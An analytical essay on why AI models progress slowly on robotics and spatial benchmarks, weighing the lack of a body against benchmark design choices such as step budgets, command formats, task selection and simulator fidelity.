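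The drone could not find its way between rooms, though, and flew towards a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway. The error came from the 3D model of the office that Fable 5's software had built from videos, and building such a model does not require quick reactions.

### A robot dog and a beach ball

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) gives a comparison with people, who do have bodies. In August 2025, eight employees without much robotics experience spent a day trying to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. They worked in two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of eight tasks, compared with six for the other team, and took about half as long on the tasks that both completed. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors, though Claude Opus 4.1 could not do even that on its own.

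Less than a year later, *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) gave the job to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first instructions and approved the commands. Opus 4.7 completed five of the programming tasks in about 12 minutes on average, compared with 264 minutes for the team that had used Claude. Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models' robotics skills, so this gain did not depend on giving them a body.

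Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. Its program could move the dog behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. People with a handheld controller could bring it back after some practice, because they saw at once when the ball went off course and adjusted the next push.

The employees who tried to write a program for the same job had also failed. Having a body helped them steer the dog, but it was not enough to help them put the skill into code. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked, so for this task knowledge of robotics could replace quick human corrections.

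### Which slow scores a missing body could explain

In VSI-Bench, a model only answers questions about a video, so touch and quick reactions are irrelevant. Of the three claims, only the claim that a model must act to learn could explain slow progress there, and the evidence weakens that claim most. After training on images and questions, without controlling anything, SenseNova-SI scored more than twice as high as its base model on MindCube, a perspective-taking test. This does not refute the claim, because no model trained without a body has reached human level across all the spatial and physical tests. However, its supporters would need to show that more recordings stop helping while acting still does. The weaker claim, that acting makes learning more efficient, remains plausible.

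Lack of touch is a better explanation for failures at inserting plugs and other tasks that involve tight contact. Slow reactions rule out catching and balancing when a language model chooses every movement. Both are limits of the equipment around the model as much as of the model itself. A force sensor or a fast control program can ease them, even if the model has never learned through a body of its own.

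## Does benchmark design explain the slow pace?

On RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 27.6% of attempts under the official step budget and in 81.9% when it could take up to ten times as many steps, with the same tasks and notes. The larger budget raised its odds of success about twelvefold. At the recent pace, a year of progress on software tasks raises the odds of success on those tasks roughly sevenfold.

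A benchmark's rules can therefore hide a lot of ability, and other design choices make robots look more capable than they are. But a rule makes progress look slow only if it lowers the scores of newer models more than those of older ones, and there is much less evidence that this happens.

### Frozen notes and ten times the steps

The RoboDojo figures come from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, which the Chinese AI company SenseTime and several partners published in October 2026. They tested GPT-6 Astra on 12 simulated benchmarks and eight real robots.

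A trained policy usually learns from demonstrations of the tasks in the test. To give GPT-6 Astra the same information, the SenseTime team let it study demonstrations first wherever a benchmark supplied them. For most RoboDojo tasks, it studied ten demonstrations and wrote a package of notes in about half an hour. The notes typically contained instructions, example movements, pictures, small helper programs and advice on recovering from mistakes. The team then froze the notes and began every attempt in a new session, so the model could not carry anything over between attempts.

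When the robot failed under the larger budget, it carried on from where it stood, and anything it had knocked over stayed where it fell.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Official budget | Up to ten times the steps | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo | Manipulation with two arms | 27.6% | 81.9% | about 12 |
| Bench2Dex | Manipulation with two robot hands | 25.6% | 61.5% | about 4.6 |
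| DexJoCo | Using tools with robot hands | 78.2% | 87.3% | about 1.9 |
| RoboLab | Tabletop tasks with one arm | 57.1% | 69.2% | about 1.7 |
| LHPR-VLN | Navigation to several goals in order | 21.1% | 28.9% | about 1.5 |
| BEHAVIOR | Household chores | 37.0% | not tested | – |

The official step budget on BEHAVIOR is already long, so the team did not extend it. The 37.0% result therefore doesn't show whether extra steps would help.

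Results on SIMPLE, a simulated humanoid benchmark, show the effects of the notes and the extra steps separately. On the 80 test cases with complete results, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 81.3% of the time with neither, 96.3% with notes alone, and 98.8% with extra steps alone or with both. Either kind of help alone worked about as well as both together, at least on tasks this close to the demonstrations. The notes probably mattered less on RoboDojo, since Zhang and colleagues measured 22.48% without them, though with different control software.

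The 81.9% cannot be used to compare GPT-6 Astra with trained policies, whose published scores all used the official step budget. Some of those policies might also improve with more steps. A policy that gets stuck with its gripper closed on nothing, as the 2025 BEHAVIOR winners' policy did before they added a rule to handle this, would probably improve very little.

### Why retries fix a missed grasp but not a spill

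Extra steps help most when a failed attempt leaves things roughly as they were. If a robot reaches for a mug and misses, for example, the mug is usually still on the table. In RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra never hung up the mugs within the official step budget, but it succeeded in four of five attempts with the larger budget.

The model succeeded in pouring liquid into a cup in three of five attempts under both budgets. In one failure, the cup tipped over early and the liquid ran onto the table. The model set the cup upright and kept pouring, but it could not recover the spilled liquid.

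A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each try succeeds with probability s, ruins the task for good with probability r and otherwise changes nothing. With unlimited tries,

chance of eventual success = s / (s + r)

If s is 20% and r is 1%, the robot eventually succeeds about 95% of the time. If r is also 20%, it succeeds only half the time, however many steps it gets. A benchmark that allows a single try would score both robots at 20%.

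Retries also fail when the model cannot tell what is wrong. In a Bench2Dex jigsaw task, GPT-6 Astra judged that all four pieces were in place but noticed that the attempt had not ended, so it kept adjusting them and pulled them apart. It failed all three attempts, even with ten times the steps. In a RoboDojo task, it hung a pair of headphones on their stand, then went back to adjust one earcup and pulled them off.

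LHPR-VLN makes some mistakes permanent, because the test moves on to the next goal whenever the robot stops, even in the wrong place. With the larger budget, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.9% of the individual goals. At that rate, it would reach three independent goals in a row about 25% of the time, close to its 28.9% success rate on routes with two to four goals. The rule about stopping is stricter than the real task, in which a person who walks into the wrong room can walk out.

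### Is a time limit part of the task?

A step budget limits the robot's movement but not the model's computation time. RoboDojo's official budgets allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement. GPT-6 Astra averaged 55 minutes of computation per attempt while the simulator was paused, and about 3.6 hours with the larger budget.

There is a good case for generous step limits. Official limits are often based on how long a person or expert program takes, and BEHAVIOR and Bench2Dex both allow 1.5 times that reference. A robot that misses once and sensibly corrects itself can run out of steps. And someone who wants the kitchen tidy by morning may not care whether the job takes ten minutes or three hours.

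Extra steps also add little to the cost of each completed task. The SenseTime team puts the price of GPT-6 Astra at roughly $1 per million tokens, so an average RoboDojo attempt costs about $12 under the official budget and $39 under the larger one. Because attempts succeed more often under the larger budget, the cost per completed task rises only from about $45 to $47, excluding the cost of preparing the notes.

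The argument against blaming benchmark design is that real conditions keep changing while a model thinks. One simulated apartment reproduces this by keeping the clock running during the model's deliberation. GPT-6 Astra watched an egg in a pan and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but the burner stayed on for about 90 more seconds and the egg charred. In another run, it put away the milk and left the refrigerator open for almost eight minutes while it carried fruit.

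Long attempts also strain real machines. Both of one robot's attempts to collect flowers ended when its torso overheated. Repeated attempts to grasp heated a robot hand to 62 °C and interrupted the work. When a humanoid picked up and dropped an object, a single attempt took more than an hour, and the model's reasoning took up about 90% of the running time.

A test should have a time limit when delay changes the result, as it does in cooking an egg. When the task is hanging up a mug, a tight step budget mostly measures how few mistakes the robot makes, which is useful to know but separate from whether it can do the task. Publishing success rates at several budgets, as the SenseTime team did, shows both.

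One widely repeated example of slowness needs correcting. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *GPT-6-Astra具身能力遭大考！* (2026), lists putting a pen in a holder, at more than four hours and $55, among GPT-6 Astra's troubles with real robots. The figures almost certainly come from simulation, because they match the averages for RoboDojo's pen-holder task with the larger budget, which were 263 minutes and 55 million tokens. GPT-6 Astra was extremely slow and expensive on that task, but it completed it in all five attempts.

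### Commands, cameras and faulty checks

In the SenseTime tests, the design choice with the largest effect was how the model gave its commands. GPT-6 Astra completed 1% of BEHAVIOR tasks when it had to specify the angle of every arm joint, and 37% when it could specify a position and orientation for each gripper and leave the joints to ordinary software. Each figure is based on one attempt at each of 100 tasks, so the 1% is a single success and the exact ratio between the figures is unreliable.

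Joint angles suit a trained policy, which learns them from recordings, but they are an awkward way for a language model to specify what a robot should do. Having to use them may explain some of the poor results of earlier language models. The command format cannot be the only cause, because GPT-5.5 could give gripper positions instead on RoboDojo and still succeeded less than 1% of the time.

Camera position matters in a similar way. One real-world task was to put a flower in a vase. With a single arm, the robot held the stem where the gripper's camera could not see the mouth of the vase, and it dropped the flower beside the vase. On a two-armed robot, GPT-6 Astra moved the free arm until that arm's camera could see the opening, then inserted the flower.

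Automatic checks can fail a robot that did what it was told, or pass one that did the task badly. In one Bench2Dex task, the robot is told to put three condiments in a box, but the check also requires two of the bottles to stand upright, which is not in the instruction. In BEHAVIOR's bacon-cooking task, bacon still counts as cooked after it has burned, and the goal does not require the robot to turn off the stove.

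LHPR-VLN had a more basic problem. On many of its 205 test routes, at least one target object never came into view along the reference path. The SenseTime team kept only the 114 routes where every target was visible. That makes the test fairer, but the 28.9% cannot be compared directly with scores on the full test.

### Tests built from questions that models got wrong

Researchers who want a hard test often keep the questions that current models fail, which guarantees that the first scores are low. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions correctly 95% of the time, with its errors falling at random, and researchers keep the 50 or so that it misses. It scores 0% on those questions, but on a second try it would get about 95% of them right. A new model with the same ability would also score about 95%, so it would appear to have improved enormously.

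In practice only some errors are random, so the effect is smaller. But selecting failures still lowers the starting score and then makes progress look faster, not slower.

Robot benchmarks have mostly been subject to the opposite selection. Somebody has to record demonstrations, so designers tend to choose tasks that people can demonstrate on a robot. This makes scores higher than they would be on the tasks people would ask a household robot to do.

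The choice of tasks within a benchmark can matter just as much. In Galbot's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts (98%) on tasks from RoboLab. The SenseTime team measured a score of 57.1% on all 120 RoboLab tasks under the official budget. Differences in control software may explain part of the gap, but a high score on a small selection of tasks is weak evidence of performance on the whole benchmark.

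A stricter scoring rule can also lower scores. A model that is right 97% of the time on a single try would be right on all of five independent tries only 86% of the time, although its ability is the same. The stricter figure is more useful for judging a robot that has to repeat a job every day.

### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

If simulators were much harder or easier than reality, simulated scores could misrepresent progress. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng et al., 2026) tested this by having GPT-6 Astra attempt each of 16 household tasks three times in a simulator and three times on a real robot. The simulator reproduced the real layout, objects, robot and camera views, with physics adjusted to match measurements of the real objects.

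The tasks are sorted by the kind of contact they involve. The simplest require a suitable grip and good alignment. Others also require control of force, for instance to open and close a drawer without shifting the cabinet. The hardest require the robot to change its grip partway through. For example, a bottle cap has to turn further than the gripper can rotate in one go, so the robot must let go, take hold again and keep turning.

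| Demands of the task | Example | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip and alignment | Hang a hat on a rack | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Also control of force | Open and close a drawer | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Also a change of grip | Unscrew a bottle cap | 0% | 0% |

Ten of the 16 tasks had the same number of successes in both settings, and the other six differed by one. This is encouraging, but four of the ten matches are the hardest tasks, where the model never succeeded in either setting. With only three attempts per setting, a 30-percentage-point difference in success rate on a single task could easily go unnoticed. The study also covers only one model, so it cannot show whether a simulator would rank several models correctly.

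NVIDIA reports that the order of policies on RoboLab, its simulated benchmark, correlates strongly with their order on RoboArena, which uses real robots, but the RoboLab leaderboard does not include a figure for the correlation. A strong correlation would mean that the better policy in simulation tends to be the better one in reality, though a policy with a 40% success rate in RoboLab could still succeed more or less often in a real kitchen. Scores on RoboLab also range from 3.4% to 86.0%, and policies that far apart are easier to rank correctly than close rivals.

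The SenseTime team's real-robot tests suggest that how closely simulated results match real ones depends on the task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts at picking up and placing rigid objects, about as well as in simulation. It folded cloth in two of four attempts on one arm. It plugged in a charger in all five simulated RoboDojo attempts with the larger budget, but never inserted a plug in 11 attempts on three real robots.

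The charger comparison isn't a fair test of the simulator, because the real robots had no notes from demonstrations and could not keep trying safely. Two of the three attempts on one arm ended when a collision triggered a fault. But a robot doing a new job in someone's home would face the same conditions. The simulated result shows what the model can do with preparation and harmless retries, so it shouldn't be used to predict performance on real plugs.

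### Fast gains under unchanged rules

RoboLab also provides some of the best evidence against design as the main explanation for slow progress. In mid-October 2026, the best trained policy on its leaderboard succeeded in 42.9% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra had reached 57.1%. By early December, NVIDIA listed AMP1, a system that uses a language model as an agent, at 86.0% over 3,000 attempts. AMP1's odds of success were about 4.6 times GPT-6 Astra's, a gain made in roughly seven weeks on the same 120 tasks. AMP1 also receives depth measurements, which may account for some of the gain.

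RoboDojo also reports a jump between successive models from one company. GPT-6 Astra far outscored GPT-5.5 with the same control software and step budget. Both jumps happened under the rules that supposedly held scores down.

An overall score can still hide where progress happens. On NVIDIA's leaderboard, a world action model called Cosmos3-Nano-Policy succeeds in 36.8% of attempts and Phoenix, which combines motion planning with a small AI model, in 34.4%. The Cosmos model succeeds almost twice as often on tasks that involve counting or spatial relations (49.3% to 25.0%), while Phoenix does better on tasks that depend on recognizing color, size or kind of object (33.6% to 26.1%). If one replaced the other as the top system, the best overall score would barely change, even though performance on these types of task would change a lot.

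Better benchmark design does not always raise scores. Removing guessable questions from spatial tests and moving the objects in LIBERO both lowered them. The generous step budget is unusual in how much it raised scores.

Scores near zero are the strongest remaining argument that benchmark design explains the slow pace. A model that turns a bottle cap halfway scores the same as one that never touches the bottle, so models can improve for a long time before their scores rise. Some progress of this kind may have occurred during the slow year before August 2026. Running GPT-5.5 on RoboDojo with ten times the steps would test this directly. If it did much better, the official step limit had hidden ability it already had. If it still failed almost everywhere, the ability to notice and correct mistakes was new in GPT-6 Astra, and the low scores of earlier models mostly reflected a real lack of ability.
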